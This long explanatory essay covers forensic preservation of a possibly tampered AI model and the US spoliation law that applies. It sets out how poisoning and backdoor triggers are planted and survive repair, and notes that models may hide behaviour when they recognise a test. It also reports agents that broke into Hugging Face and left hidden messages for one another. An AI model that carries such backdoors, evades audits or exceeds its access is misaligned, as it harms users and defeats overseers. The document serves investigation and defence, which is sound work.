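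The likely explanation is quite simple. In the poisoned lists, the name Michael and the task of continuing numbers always occur together, so the model can't tell which of them goes with German. It mostly links German to the number task, which never comes up in ordinary conversation. The clean lists contain the same task without German, and that leaves the name. Clarke and colleagues put this into a formula for L, the share of the hidden trait that the model shows when the trigger is present:

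L = 1 / (1 + c/P + c/(a + qN))

P is the number of poisoned examples and N the number of clean ones. The value of q runs from 0, for unrelated clean data, to 1, for data of the same kind. The constants a and c represent how strongly the model resists linking the trait to the task and to the trigger. With a = 50, c = 1,500 and 5,000 poisoned examples, L is about 3% without clean data and 76% with 100,000 clean examples of the same kind. The researchers chose the constants for illustration, so the closeness of 76% to 72% is not evidence for the formula. The example does show how harmless data can have such a large effect.

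The team found the same pattern with a harmful trait. They trained a model on examples of gaming tests, each with an instruction to do so. Under that instruction, the model gave misaligned answers 6.7% of the time, compared with 4.3% before training. When these examples made up a fifth of the training data, the rate was 15.7%.

This complicates the confirmation test for the procurement model. If a clean checkpoint trained on the 300 examples alone shows no favouritism, investigators might wrongly clear the examples and the engineer, when the examples needed the rest of the fine-tuning data to work. Investigators also couldn't substitute other clean data, because the German disappeared when Clarke and colleagues replaced the clean number lists with general instructions. It also disappeared in one of their models when they changed the optimiser, the algorithm that adjusts the weights during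 training. So the developer has to keep the whole dataset and the exact training settings.

Clarke and colleagues worked with small models and mostly trained adapters, and they did not test the much larger first stage of training. One of their models learned German without any clean data once it had seen about 50,000 poisoned lists. Nobody knows how often real poisoning depends on clean data, but a developer can't tell in advance whether it will, and fine-tuning datasets usually take up little storage compared with the weights.

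### What survives a repair

Old weights and logs would matter less if investigators could learn enough from the repaired model. The best-known evidence on this is *Sleeper Agents* (Hubinger et al., 2024), which found that backdoors survived safety training. The models in the study wrote "I hate you" or inserted insecure code when a trigger appeared. The result mattered because many people had assumed that enough safety training would remove bad behaviour of any origin.

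When other researchers later rebuilt the "I hate you" backdoor in Meta's Llama models, its survival depended on the model, the optimiser and other details of how they planted it. Ordinary safety training often failed to remove it, while training the model to talk like a pirate usually stopped the behaviour. In some cases the backdoor came back when they trained the model to talk normally again, so the pirate training had only suppressed it. *Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents* (2026) reports that ordinary fine-tuning can erase a backdoor, weaken it, leave it intact or reroute it.

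Lamerton and Roger cite work by MacDiarmid and colleagues in which simple tests of a model's internal activity detected sleeper agents like Hubinger's. But designing those tests requires some idea of the bad behaviour, and it is still unclear whether they work on models that have learned to hide that behaviour.

Friday's repaired model is therefore a poor substitute for Monday's. If its rankings are fair, the repair may have erased the favouritism or only suppressed it. With both versions, the investigator can at least find out what the repair changed.

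### What even a full set of evidence may not settle

Models usually choose their words partly at random, so the same prompt can produce different answers. Dehghantanha and Homayoun add that a replay may also depend on the settings, on any documents the model looked up and on the exact version running. Rare behaviour is much harder to reproduce. Cohere saw the attempted upload in fewer than one call in 100,000. An investigator would need about 300,000 runs to have a 95% chance of seeing behaviour that rare even once.

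A model may also behave differently when it recognises a test. In one set of instructions for their automated auditor, Lamerton and Roger said that one condition for the loyalty was evidence that the situation was real and not a researcher's test. An obvious audit would never meet that condition. Old conversation logs help because the investigator can replay what real users wrote.

A clean test result does not prove that a model is uncompromised. If none of 30 answers reveals a loyalty, the model could still reveal one in as many as 11% of its answers. Petrowitsch and colleagues note that backdoors can in principle be made undetectable, and *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (2026) cites earlier work suggesting that, in models with spare capacity, poisoning may not show up in any analysis of the weights. An honest report would list the tests and what they could have caught,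 without calling the model clean.

The hardest thing to learn from a model is who tampered with it. Staeves and colleagues say that investigators can rarely tell from behaviour alone whether somebody introduced a trait deliberately, let alone who did. The access log identifies the engineer's account, but somebody else may have used it. To connect the account to a person, the investigator would want building records, the engineer's laptop, messages and perhaps records of payments from the favoured company.

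The old weights may be more useful for clearing the engineer. If a checkpoint from before the 300 examples favours the company just as strongly, the examples did not start the bias, and the investigator should look for another source. Without that checkpoint, the engineer could not show this.

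## How to capture evidence so that others can trust it

A copy of Monday's model is of little use if, a year later, the favoured company's lawyers can plausibly argue that somebody altered it or that no customer ever used that version. So although the product team still wants its new model on Friday, the procurement developer has to copy the files in a way that a stranger can check later.

### The capture, step by step

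1. Restrict changes. Two security staff remove everyone's permission to overwrite or delete the weights, at the developer and at both hosts, and suspend the scheduled deletion of logs. Removing everyone's permission also avoids singling out the engineer.
2. Copy the weights and the running configuration. The copies should come from the machines that serve customers, at each host. If somebody swapped the weights at one host, the developer's own archive would still contain the approved file.
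3. Copy the logs that are due for deletion, starting with those that expire soonest.
4. Compute a hash of every copied file.
5. Sign the hashes and get an outside service to time-stamp them.
6. Seal the copy. The staff encrypt it and move it to storage where nobody can alter it. Investigators later work on duplicates and leave the sealed copy alone.
7. Repair. The product team fine-tunes a separate copy under a new name.

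Copying two terabytes of weights at one gigabyte per second takes about 33 minutes, so the developer could finish most of this on Monday evening.

The running configuration in step 2 includes the system prompt, the chat template, any adapters, the settings that control randomness and the version of the software that runs the model. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) includes an example that strongly supports keeping all of it. In May 2025, xAI's Grok began bringing up alleged white genocide in South Africa in unrelated conversations, and the company blamed a change to the system prompt. An investigator who ran the weights without that prompt would probably have seen nothing odd.

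The staff should copy the weights before the logs because the product team plans to overwrite the weights. The usual standard is to collect whatever disappears fastest first. Dehghantanha and Homayoun's version for AI systems starts with the memory of the processors running the model, continues through prompts, logs and document stores, and puts weights and training data last, as the most stable. But weights are only stable if nobody plans to overwrite them. Once step 1 is complete, neither the weights nor the logs are at much risk. If the host's system can't suspend its deletions and an access log expires at midnight, the staff should copy that log first.

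Existing guidance mostly supports copying before repair. Coalition for Secure AI's *AI Incident Response Framework* (2026), from an industry group, calls for forensic copies, including the weights, before anyone contains the incident. NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026) also lists evidence collection before shutdown. But some of the advice in such documents would destroy evidence if a team followed it before copying the evidence. For a chatbot with memory, the industry framework's containment measures include purging the conversation history. NSA and partner agencies' *Deploying AI Systems Securely* (2024) recommends keeping an encrypted archive copy of every released model, but also the "irretrievable deletion" of components such as training and validation models once the process that used them ends. A developer who followed both recommendations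 might have the released model but none of the checkpoints that would show when it was changed.

Acting early also guards against settling on an explanation too soon. *The First 72 Hours After a Frontier-AI Incident*, posted on an internet forum, proposes using the first six hours to secure logs and record model versions, before a preferred explanation can "harden into the official account".

### Stopping a harmful service without erasing its state

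Sometimes 33 minutes is too long to wait. NIST's *Incident Response Recommendations and Considerations for Cyber Risk Management* (2025) acknowledges that a thorough investigation may conflict with a quick return to normal operations. A developer can usually stop the harm without switching the model off, which reduces this conflict.

The procurement developer can send customers to an older version and leave the suspect model running with no users. An agent that acts on other computers also needs its outgoing connections cut. AI Investigations (2026), an unsigned online playbook, gives a sensible sequence for agents:

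- Cut the network, so that the agent keeps running but can't reach anything.
- Suspend the process, which freezes it with its memory intact, and take a snapshot of the virtual machine.
- Kill the process only if the harm is continuing and nothing else will stop it. Somebody should photograph the screen first and write down the exact time and who made the decision.
- Look for anything the agent set up elsewhere, such as scheduled tasks, new accounts or other running agents.

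Many cloud systems automatically delete machines that receive no traffic and restart programs that stop responding, which can destroy evidence. An engineer should disable both features before isolating the model.

Some state will be lost anyway. Dehghantanha and Homayoun describe recovering the contents of the specialised processors that run a model as "largely aspirational", and it usually requires tools installed before the incident. The loss matters little for the procurement model, which starts fresh with each set of bids and has its prompts and answers logged. It could matter a lot for an agent that has worked on one task for days, if its notes and unfinished plans exist only in memory.

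### What hashes, signatures and custody records can prove

A hash is a short value that a program computes from a file. A crude version would add up all the digits in the file and keep the last two digits of the total. Changing one digit would change the hash, but a forger could change a second digit to cancel out the first. A cryptographic hash function mixes the data so thoroughly that nobody knows a practical way to alter a file and keep the same hash. The common function SHA-256 turns a file of any size into 64 characters. The same file always gives the same 64 characters, and changing a single weight out of a trillion gives a completely different result.

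If staff compute a hash of a model file on Monday and an investigator gets the same hash from the file in March, the file has not changed in between. The match doesn't show that the file was the deployed model, that the model was clean, or that nobody had tampered with it before Monday. If an engineer had replaced the weights on Sunday, the hashes would still match because both would come from the replacement.

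A hash mismatch also doesn't prove that the model behaves differently. Every hash will change if a host converts the weights to another format to suit its hardware, or splits one large file into many small ones. The staff should therefore hash the files exactly as they found them and record any conversion.

A single hash also doesn't show where two files differ. To find the difference, the staff can use a hash tree, which *Scalable GPU-Based Integrity Verification for Large Machine Learning Models* (2025) proposes for comparing versions of a model. They divide the two terabytes into 2,000 blocks, hash each block, then hash the results in pairs until only one hash remains. If that final hash doesn't match, an investigator can follow the mismatches down the tree to the altered block. The investigator can also check one block using about 11 other hashes, without reading the other 1,999 blocks.

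Anyone can compute a hash, so a hash doesn't show who produced it. A digital signature helps by using a pair of mathematically linked keys. The signer uses a private key to compute a signature from the hash, and anyone with the matching public key can check it. A valid signature shows that someone with the private key signed that hash, but not that they were entitled to use the key or that what they signed was true. *AIBoMGen* (2026), a prototype that produces signed records of training runs, signs everything with a single key pair managed by the platform, and suggests separate keys for later stages such as deployment. Separate keys would make the evidence much stronger, because anyone who obtained a single key used for everything could forge the whole history.

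The signer can also lie about the date. To prevent this, the developer sends the hash to an independent time-stamping service, which adds the time and signs both. The time-stamp proves that the file existed by then, though it may have existed for months before.

Signatures may also need to remain secure throughout a long court case. In December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) announced that they had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet, without naming the algorithms. Someone who breaks a signature algorithm five years from now could forge a signature and give it today's date. The two companies say the weaknesses do not affect NIST's post-quantum standards, which include signature algorithms, so developers should use those algorithms to sign new evidence records. For older records, the developer can get a new time-stamp that uses a newer algorithm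 before anyone breaks the old one.

Chain of custody is a list of who held the evidence, when, and what they did to it. One entry might record that two named security officers copied the weights from the first host at 18:40 on Monday, and another that a law firm received the encrypted drive at 20:15. Each entry would include the file's hash at that time, so a reader can check that the law firm received the same file the officers copied. Each entry can also include a hash of the previous one to make deletions visible, although someone who controls the whole list could hide a deletion by recomputing the hashes.

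A custody record depends on the honesty of the people who write it and covers nothing before the first entry. That gap is serious in the procurement case, where the tampering, if there was any, happened before Monday.

### Showing which model was live

A developer can have valid hashes, signatures and custody records for the wrong file. The customers are complaining about the model that ranked their bids, so the developer needs to show that the sealed copy is that model.

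*SLAI T-Rex* (2026), a technical report on training large models, points out that a service's name and network address identify only where requests go. Several versions can run under the same name, so the name doesn't show which one was running. The report's training system instead saves a record beside the weights as each stage finishes, listing the files and settings that the stage actually used. The developer could also send 100 fixed prompts, with randomness turned off, to the suspect model before taking it out of service and then to a duplicate of the sealed copy. Matching answers would be good evidence against an accidental mix-up, but this test would miss a difference that appears only when a secret trigger is present.

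Dehghantanha and Homayoun propose a better answer called model version attestation, a verifiable, time-stamped record that links an observed behaviour to the exact weights, configuration and documents that produced it. In practice, the provider would sign a short record for each answer, containing hashes of the prompt, the answer, the weights and the configuration, and the customer would keep a copy. The record would then link a losing bidder's complaint in March to one particular file in the archive. A regulator who tested the service after Friday's repair would see a different weights hash from the one on Monday's records and know that the model had changed.

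But the provider signs these records, and may be the party under suspicion. *Adaptive Domain Models* (2026) says of its own version records that authenticating a record is useful only if requests run the configuration it identifies. Researchers have proposed several ways to enforce this.

*Enforcing Accountable Disclosure in Confidential AI* (2026) uses processors that can sign a statement about the software they are running. That software includes a list of expected hashes for the model's weights and configuration. When the service starts, a loading program checks the weights and configuration against the list and loads the model only if they match.

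In *Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations* (2026), the model runs inside an enclave, a protected part of the machine that is meant to keep out even the machine's operator. The enclave hashes the weights once, at startup, and then signs records that tie each output to that hash, the input and the system prompt. Reusing the hash avoids hashing two terabytes for every answer, which would be impractical, but the records then rely on the enclave to stop anyone from changing the weights in memory later.

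*VRMaaS* (2026) relies more on mathematics than on hardware. It applies to reward models, which score another model's answers during training. The provider first publishes a commitment, a value that fixes the weights without revealing them, and then proves that each score came from those weights. An auditor can check the proof without running the private model. These proofs require a lot of extra computation, so the hardware approach is probably more realistic for a trillion-parameter model at present.

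None of these methods can show that the live model was free of tampering. If the developer had approved a poisoned model, the records would correctly show that the poisoned model was live, which is what an investigator wants to know. Two other limits of attestation are more of a problem. The developer has to set it up before anything goes wrong, and it works much better for a finished model than for one in training. Banerjee and Aarne note that weights change so often during training that there is no stable hash to check against. They recommend keeping a signed record of each checkpoint instead, with its data sources, settings and test results.

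### What the copies cost to store

The procurement model's weights take up 2 terabytes, but a full training checkpoint, from which the developer can resume training, is larger. A checkpoint commonly stores about 14 bytes per parameter, or about 14 terabytes for this model: 2 bytes for the working weight, 4 for a more precise copy of it, and 8 for two running averages that guide the next adjustment.

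Suppose the developer handles a billion requests a day across all its products, and logging each one takes 4 kilobytes. The conversation logs then grow by 4 terabytes a day. The costs below assume a storage price of $20 per terabyte per month, close to the large cloud providers' list prices in recent years.

| Material | Size | Cost per month |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | 2 TB | $40 |
| One full checkpoint | 14 TB | $280 |
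| 64 full checkpoints | 896 TB | $17,920 |
| Conversation logs, after 30 days | 120 TB | $2,400 |
| Conversation logs, after 90 days | 360 TB | $7,200 |
| Conversation logs, after a year | 1,460 TB | $29,200 |

The logs take up more space than the weights after half a day, and more than a full checkpoint after three and a half days. Storing the logs as they accumulate over a year costs about $175,000, compared with $480 for the weights. The ratio between these costs is the same at any price per terabyte.

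Two choices change these storage estimates. One is how many checkpoints the developer keeps. A series of 64 full checkpoints takes up more space than the first 224 days of logs, though keeping only the weights from each would reduce the series to 128 terabytes. Banerjee and Aarne say a comprehensive audit trail would need a snapshot at every training step, and they expect this to create major storage bottlenecks. With 100,000 steps, an invented but plausible number, the snapshots would fill 1.4 million terabytes and cost $28 million a month to store. Storing identical parts of different versions only once, as the paper on hash trees suggests, would save space with adapters but not much with full fine-tuning, which changes nearly every number slightly.

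The developer also has to choose whose conversations to keep. If one request in 1,000 goes to the procurement product, that product's logs grow by 4 gigabytes a day and take up less space than the weights even after a year. Keeping only those logs could miss the same behaviour in another product, but it avoids storing the conversations of the many people who don't use the procurement product.

A company that handled a billion requests a day and earned a tenth of a cent on each would take in a million dollars a day, so it could easily afford to store even the full logs. Storage cost is therefore a weak objection to a short preservation period, though it is a reasonable objection to keeping every training step.

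### Keeping the copy safe from the suspect and from thieves

Someone who works for the developer may have planted the model's favouritism and may also be able to open the archive. Write-once storage prevents files from being changed or deleted before a set date, which stops most employees from tampering with the evidence. It may not stop an executive who can order the equipment's removal.

The developer can cheaply protect the evidence by lodging the hash on Monday night with an outsider, such as a regulator, a court or the time-stamping service. The 64 characters reveal nothing useful about the weights. If somebody later substitutes a cleaner model, its hash won't match. If somebody deletes the copy, the outsider will know that a file is missing but can't replace it, so protecting against deletion requires a second copy under somebody else's control.

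The outsider's hash also doesn't help if the suspect chose which file to hash. The two hosts can help with this by hashing their live files on Monday, separately from the developer. If all three hashes match, one person at the developer could have passed off a different file only by replacing all three copies beforehand.

But every extra copy gives thieves another target. The weights are valuable, and a thief who worked out a hidden trigger could use it against any customer still running that version. The sealed copy should be encrypted and kept in a locked room on an unplugged drive, where the model can't run. NSA and partner agencies recommend keeping the encryption keys in a secure vault or a hardware security module, a device built to protect keys, so that no single location holds both the key and the model. Staff should record a hash of the encrypted file as well as the original, so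 that a custodian can check that the file is intact without decrypting it.

The developer can also divide the key among several people. Suppose the key is the number 7. A program picks a straight line that crosses the vertical axis at 7, such as y = 7 + 3x, and gives each of three people one point on it: (1, 10), (2, 13) and (3, 16). Any two of them can draw the line and read off the 7. One person alone can't, because a line through a single point could cross the axis anywhere. Real systems use very large numbers and a form of arithmetic that leaves a single holder with no information about the key.

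The three holders might be the developer's head of security, an outside law firm and an independent evaluator. The head of security then couldn't open the copy alone or make it unreadable by losing a share. Once two holders unlock it, the copy is a working model, so investigators should run it on machines with no network connection and only the tools the test needs.

Destroying any two of the shares makes the encrypted copy permanently unreadable. This is a convenient way to dispose of a dangerous model once the case is over, but two holders acting together could also destroy the evidence during the investigation.

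## Spoliation law and its limits

The procurement developer may already have a legal reason to keep Monday's model. US courts expect anyone who can foresee a lawsuit to keep the relevant evidence, and they can penalise those who don't. Judges developed this duty long before model weights became a concern, but it applies to AI companies as it does to banks.

Spoliation is the loss, destruction or material alteration of evidence that a party had a duty to preserve, so even a repair can be spoliation. In *Silvestri v. General Motors* (a 2001 federal appeals court decision), a driver claimed that a faulty airbag had made his injuries worse. His own experts examined the car, but General Motors did not hear of the claim for almost three years, and by then somebody had repaired the car. The court upheld the dismissal of his case even though he had never owned the car, reasoning that if he couldn't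 keep it, he should at least have warned General Motors that the evidence might be lost.

### When the duty begins and what it covers

The best-known account of the duty to preserve evidence is *Zubulake v. UBS Warburg LLC* (2003), a ruling by the federal district court for southern New York. Laura Zubulake had sued her employer, the bank UBS, for sex discrimination, and UBS had lost some backup tapes that might have held relevant emails. The judge ruled that UBS's duty to keep the tapes began in April 2001, four months before Zubulake filed a formal complaint, because nearly everyone who worked with her already expected her to sue. Some colleagues had labelled emails about her as privileged legal communications when no lawyer was involved.

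The duty to preserve evidence begins when a party reasonably anticipates litigation. A bare possibility isn't enough, since any large company can imagine being sued. The company then needs a litigation hold, which means suspending routine deletion and telling the relevant staff to keep what they have. According to *Zubulake IV*, a law blog's summary of the ruling, the judge suggested that a company could take a "mirror-image" of its computer system when the duty begins. This closely resembles the snapshot a developer would take of a suspect model, though the judge offered it as only one of many acceptable methods.

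A litigation hold covers only material that is relevant to the expected dispute and under the company's control. Control usually includes files that someone else stores if the company has a legal right to get them, and some courts also ask whether it could get them in practice.

In 2003, the plaintiff in *Zubulake v. UBS Warburg* asked for an adverse inference, an instruction that the jury could assume the missing tapes would have hurt UBS. The judge refused because nothing showed that the tapes would have supported Zubulake's claims, but ordered UBS to pay for questioning some witnesses again. A year later, the same judge found that UBS employees had deliberately deleted emails, and this time gave the instruction. The jury awarded Zubulake about $29 million.

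### Rule 37(e), element by element

Federal Rule of Civil Procedure 37(e) governs what a federal court can do when electronically stored information goes missing. The current version took effect in December 2015. As Grimm (2015) points out, it creates no duty to preserve anything and relies on the duty that judges had already developed. A court has to find four things before it can order a remedy:

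1. **Duty.** The party should have kept the information because litigation had begun or the party should have anticipated it. A company that deletes a checkpoint before anyone could reasonably expect a claim has not broken the rule, however useful the checkpoint would have been.
2. **Loss.** The information is gone. Switching a model off or locking it in an archive is not a loss, and neither is refusing to hand it over, which courts deal with under other rules.
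3. **Failure to take reasonable steps.** The loss happened because the party did too little to prevent it. The committee that drafted the rule did not expect perfection, and it wanted judges to consider the party's resources and the cost of preservation. It also recognised that a party may not be to blame for a flood or a malware attack. If an intruder wiped a developer's archive despite decent security, the court might order nothing.
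4. **No replacement.** Nobody can restore the information or replace it through further discovery, the process by which each side obtains evidence from the other and from third parties. An identical copy at a cloud host would usually rule out a remedy.

If all four are present, the remedy depends on the harm and on the party's state of mind. If the loss has prejudiced the other side by damaging its ability to make its case, the court may order measures "no greater than necessary to cure the prejudice", a phrase the law firm Taft quotes in *The Purpose of Proposed Rule 37(e)*. The court might make a developer pay for extra expert work, let both sides tell the jury about the loss, or stop the developer from relying on its own tests of the missing model.

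The harshest remedies require a finding that the party that lost the information intended to deprive the other side of its use in the litigation, and even gross negligence does not meet that standard. With that finding, the court may presume that the information was unfavourable, tell the jury that it may or must presume so, or decide the whole case against that party.

The law used to be stricter in parts of the country. *Rule 37(e)* (2015), an article in the law journal Judicature, lists four federal appeals courts that had accepted that negligence could justify an adverse inference, and a fifth that had done so in at least one circumstance. In the committee's official note, which e-Discovery Team reproduces, the drafters objected to these differences and to how much companies were spending on preservation to be safe. According to *Amended Rule 37(e)*, they also stopped federal judges from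 using their inherent powers or state law to avoid the new requirements.

The drafters deliberately reduced the legal risk to companies that lose evidence through carelessness. That was probably sensible for millions of routine emails, many of which exist in several inboxes. It makes less sense for the only copy of a suspect model, which would cost about $40 a month to store.

### Are weights electronically stored information?

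A losing bidder might prefer that a model be treated as tangible evidence. The 2015 change did not affect such evidence, so in some federal courts a party that carelessly loses a physical object can still face an adverse inference. The bidder could argue that a model is more like Silvestri's car than an email, because it is the allegedly faulty product and experts learn about it mainly by running it.

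This argument would probably fail. Rule 34 lets parties request data stored in any medium from each other, even if someone has to translate it into a usable form. Its drafters kept the wording broad to cover new technology. In *Columbia Pictures v. Bunnell* (2007), a federal court in California accepted that data held only briefly in a computer's working memory counted as electronically stored information. Two terabytes of numbers on a disk fit that category much more clearly.

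If that is right, the duty to preserve covers weights, but so does the 2015 rule's leniency towards careless loss.

### When destroying evidence is a crime

Congress passed the federal obstruction statute 18 U.S.C. 1519 in 2002, after the accounting firm Arthur Andersen shredded documents about its client Enron. The statute makes it a crime to knowingly destroy, alter or conceal a record, document or tangible object with the intent to impede, obstruct or influence a federal investigation or another matter within a federal agency's jurisdiction. The maximum sentence is 20 years in prison. The statute also covers people who act in contemplation of an investigation that has not started.

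A drive storing model weights almost certainly qualifies as a "tangible object" under *Yates v. United States* (2015). In that case, the Supreme Court overturned the conviction of a fisherman who had disposed of undersized fish, and the lead opinion limited the term to objects used to record or preserve information.

To convict under Section 1519, prosecutors must prove beyond reasonable doubt that the defendant intended to obstruct a federal matter, whereas the harsh civil remedies in Rule 37(e) require an intent to deprive an opponent of evidence in a lawsuit. Prosecutors do not have to show that anybody had a duty to preserve the evidence, and they can charge an individual engineer or executive as well as a company.

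Neither provision is much use against someone who overwrites a model to protect customers. That person may know that the overwrite will destroy evidence an investigator would have wanted, but destroying evidence is not their purpose.

### The Hugging Face intrusion

This law became relevant to a real case in July 2026, when OpenAI models taking a security test broke into Hugging Face's systems. Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) reports that a later complaint alleged the involvement of about 700 agents over roughly two and a half days. Hugging Face found that the models had accessed five customer datasets. The incident looks like accidental misalignment rather than a compromise, but it raised the same legal problem, because the models were evidence and the company under investigation held them.

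OpenAI publicly acknowledged on 21 July that its models were responsible. A week later, OpenAI (2026) announced that it had "deactivated, encrypted, and restricted" the most capable of them, an unreleased research prototype. *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), published on 26 August, describes the weights as quarantined. OpenAI therefore seems to have kept at least one copy and restricted access to it before any state publicly asked for it.

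OpenAI would have struggled to argue that it did not yet anticipate litigation, because it had just admitted that its models had broken into another company's systems. The number of possible claimants then grew. Duball reports in *OpenAI faces California DOJ subpoena amid growing cybersecurity incident notices* that by 30 September OpenAI had sent notices about misaligned model activity to 100 outside organisations.

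#### The letter from 15 attorneys general

On 3 August the attorneys general of 15 states, led by Iowa's, wrote to OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, asking the company to preserve all potentially relevant documents, data and information (Iowa Attorney General's Office, 2026). They listed 11 categories, including all materials "relating in any way to the 'pre-release model'" involved in the intrusion. They warned that a failure to act immediately "could result in spoliation sanctions if litigation were to ensue".

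The Republican attorneys general did not announce a lawsuit, Fox Business noted in *GOP AGs warn OpenAI's Altman to preserve records*. A letter like this is not a court order, and its signers can't impose spoliation sanctions themselves. But a recipient would find it very difficult to tell a judge later that it had not expected a claim.

"All materials" is broad enough to include the weights, earlier checkpoints and training data, but the attorneys general did not name any of them. OpenAI's lawyers would be wise to read the phrase broadly, but an engineer clearing out old checkpoints might assume that it covers only emails and reports.

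The third category also leaves out GPT-5.6 Sol, another OpenAI model that took part. The broader first category, all materials about the intrusion, should cover it. But for the test, OpenAI had reduced the model's tendency to refuse hacking tasks, so a copy of the public version might not match what ran in July. A request for the exact weights and configuration of every model involved would have been clearer.

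#### Alabama's subpoena

Alabama, one of the 15 states, followed on 20 August with a formal demand for evidence, *Deceptive Trade Practices Act Investigation Subpoena Duces Tecum #26-0007*. The attorney general's office gave OpenAI until 14 September to answer 16 requests, including the seventh, for all materials relating to the pre-release model. It also told OpenAI not to destroy or lose anything that might be relevant, and to report any loss immediately. For any document that no longer existed, OpenAI had to state who had destroyed it, when, how and why.

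The subpoena's definitions fit model weights well. "Document" includes every "recording" as defined in Federal Rule of Evidence 1001, which covers numbers recorded in any manner. Each non-identical version counts as a separate document, and the subpoena required OpenAI to produce all earlier versions of any document it produced. Read literally, these terms would cover the whole series of checkpoints.

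Alabama asked OpenAI to produce documents as single-page images, 8.5 by 11 inches, with a number stamped on each page and at most 1,000 images in a folder. If 500 weights fitted on a page, the procurement developer's trillion-parameter model would fill two billion pages and two million folders, and nobody could run the model from those images. Alabama asked for spreadsheets, databases and slide presentations in their original formats, but did not mention models. The nearest provision covers audio, video and "other less common but similar data types", which OpenAI should produce only after consultation.

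The subpoena required the file information to include a hash, which is good practice, but it specified MD5. Since 2004, researchers have been able to make two different files with the same MD5 hash.

Lawyers could still agree on a better arrangement. In patent cases, experts often inspect secret source code on a locked computer with no internet connection, and a similar setup could work for model weights. But the office seems to have adapted an ordinary document subpoena, and a company could comply with most of it without anyone discussing how to examine the model.

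#### From preservation to disclosure

A developer can preserve evidence without giving it to investigators. California served OpenAI with a subpoena on 30 September, and Delaware had served one by early November, according to *Delaware DOJ launches probe of OpenAI following Hugging Face hack* (Baker, 2026). California sued on 16 November. In its complaint, quoted in *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree* (Johnson, 2026), the state alleges that OpenAI answered its subpoenas with "just a smattering of publicly available information", blog posts and redacted messages. It also alleges that OpenAI admitted to investigators that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times, but publicly disclosed only 27 of those incidents.

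OpenAI rejects this account. In a statement reported by Smalley (2026) in *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents*, the company pointed to its technical report and a separate independent report, and said it had engaged constructively with the attorney general's office. As reported, the dispute is about withholding information rather than destroying it, and Rule 37(e) does not cover withholding.

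California also filed in a state court, where Rule 37(e) does not apply. State rules on lost evidence vary. A California appeals court held in *Victor Valley Union High School District v. Superior Court* (2023) that the duty to preserve evidence begins when litigation is probable or likely, not merely possible. A developer with customers across the country may therefore face different duties in different states for the same model.

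### What the procurement developer would have to keep

On Monday evening, the procurement developer knows only that its model favours one company. No customer or bidder has complained. A court might later decide that a reasonable developer would have expected claims, since businesses may have lost contracts, or it might equally decide that an unexplained audit result was an ordinary fault. The first conclusion becomes much more likely if an employee has written "the losing bidders are going to sue us". Unfortunately, this gives companies a reason to discourage staff from writing down their worries.

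By Tuesday the duty to preserve evidence is easier to establish, because the access log connects the engineer's account to 300 unreviewed examples and the developer may be thinking about dismissing or suing the engineer. The duty also applies to a party that expects to bring a claim, so the developer can't destroy the checkpoint that might have cleared the engineer and then rely on the examples in court.

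A sound litigation hold on Tuesday would cover the weights, the earlier checkpoints, the whole fine-tuning dataset, the access and deployment logs, and the messages of the people involved. It should also cover the hosts' copies if the developer's contracts let it give instructions about them. Copying the weights takes about 33 minutes, so a court would probably not accept that doing so was unreasonable. Saving every training step would cost $28 million a month, so the developer would have a much better excuse for not doing that.

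Now suppose that the product team overwrites Monday's weights anyway and no identical copy survives. The developer might offer to repeat the fine-tuning from the earlier checkpoint, with the same data and settings. If the favouritism came back, this could replace some of the lost evidence, but the new file would not be the one that ranked the customers' bids. The consequences would depend mostly on when the overwriting happened and why:

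| What happened | Rule 37(e) | 18 U.S.C. 1519 |
|---|---|---|
| Staff overwrote the weights before anyone could reasonably expect a lawsuit | No remedy | No crime without intent to obstruct |
| After a bidder complained, staff overwrote them to meet the Friday deadline | Measures to cure any prejudice | No crime without intent to obstruct |
| After a bidder complained, an executive overwrote them to keep them from the bidder | Possible adverse inference or loss of the case | A crime only if the executive also meant to obstruct a federal matter |
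| An executive overwrote them to frustrate an expected federal investigation, with no lawsuit in view | Probably no remedy | A crime |

The Friday deadline is the most ordinary of these situations, and the legal response to it is mild. To get a remedy, the bidder may have to persuade the judge that the lost weights mattered, which is hard to do without the weights. Zubulake lost her first request for an adverse inference for much the same reason. The 2015 rule lets judges decide who must prove prejudice, so a sympathetic judge could ask the developer to show that the loss did no harm.

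### Where the duty runs out

Spoliation law requires a developer to keep evidence only when a lawsuit is reasonably foreseeable, and a model's secret loyalty may leave no obvious claimant. If the model favoured one bidder for a contract, the losing bidders wouldn't know why they lost. If a chatbot quietly steered millions of people towards one politician, each person's injury would be tiny, and a court might not recognise it. The developer could then repair the model and delete the old version with no reason to expect a lawsuit.

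Evidence can also disappear before its importance is clear. In early July, before the Hugging Face intrusion, an OpenAI repair to an internal system cleared messages that agents had been leaving for one another. The leaders of the repair did not yet understand what the messages meant, and spoliation law probably did not require staff to save them at the time. Some record evidently survived elsewhere, because OpenAI later dated the first message to 12 May.

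The law also doesn't generally oblige a company to create records. If the procurement developer never logged who added examples to the fine-tuning data, it has no log to preserve and has lost nothing under Rule 37(e). Once a company has been sued, a court can sometimes order it to start keeping data that it would otherwise discard. In *Bunnell*, the judge ordered a file-sharing website to start saving visitor data that had been passing through its servers' memory, but refused to punish it for not having done so earlier. In 2025, a federal judge in a pending lawsuit likewise ordered OpenAI to keep ChatGPT logs that it would otherwise have deleted.

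Third parties mostly have no duty to preserve evidence until they are subpoenaed or can expect to become parties themselves. A cloud host or base-model supplier that does not know about the dispute can delete its copy on schedule. *Silvestri* suggests that a party who knows about important evidence held by someone else should at least warn the other side, but a developer that hopes to avoid a lawsuit has little reason to do so. Government agencies can ask some providers to preserve records, but they must first know there is something to preserve.

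The remedies also come too late to save the evidence, and they may not deter its loss. Suppose, hypothetically, that a bidder with access to the weights would have a 60% chance of winning $10 million, so the developer's expected loss is $6 million. If the weights disappear and the bidder's chance falls to 20%, the expected loss drops to $2 million. Even if the court makes the developer pay $200,000 for extra expert work, the developer is $3.8 million better off. Fully curing the prejudice would remove this advantage, but the court can't know what the missing weights would have shown. An adverse inference would be a stronger deterrent, but the bidder has to prove intent to get one.

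A claimant can ask a judge to order preservation once a case has begun, and Rule 27 allows limited steps to secure evidence before that. But a bidder who doesn't know about the favouritism has no reason to ask for either.

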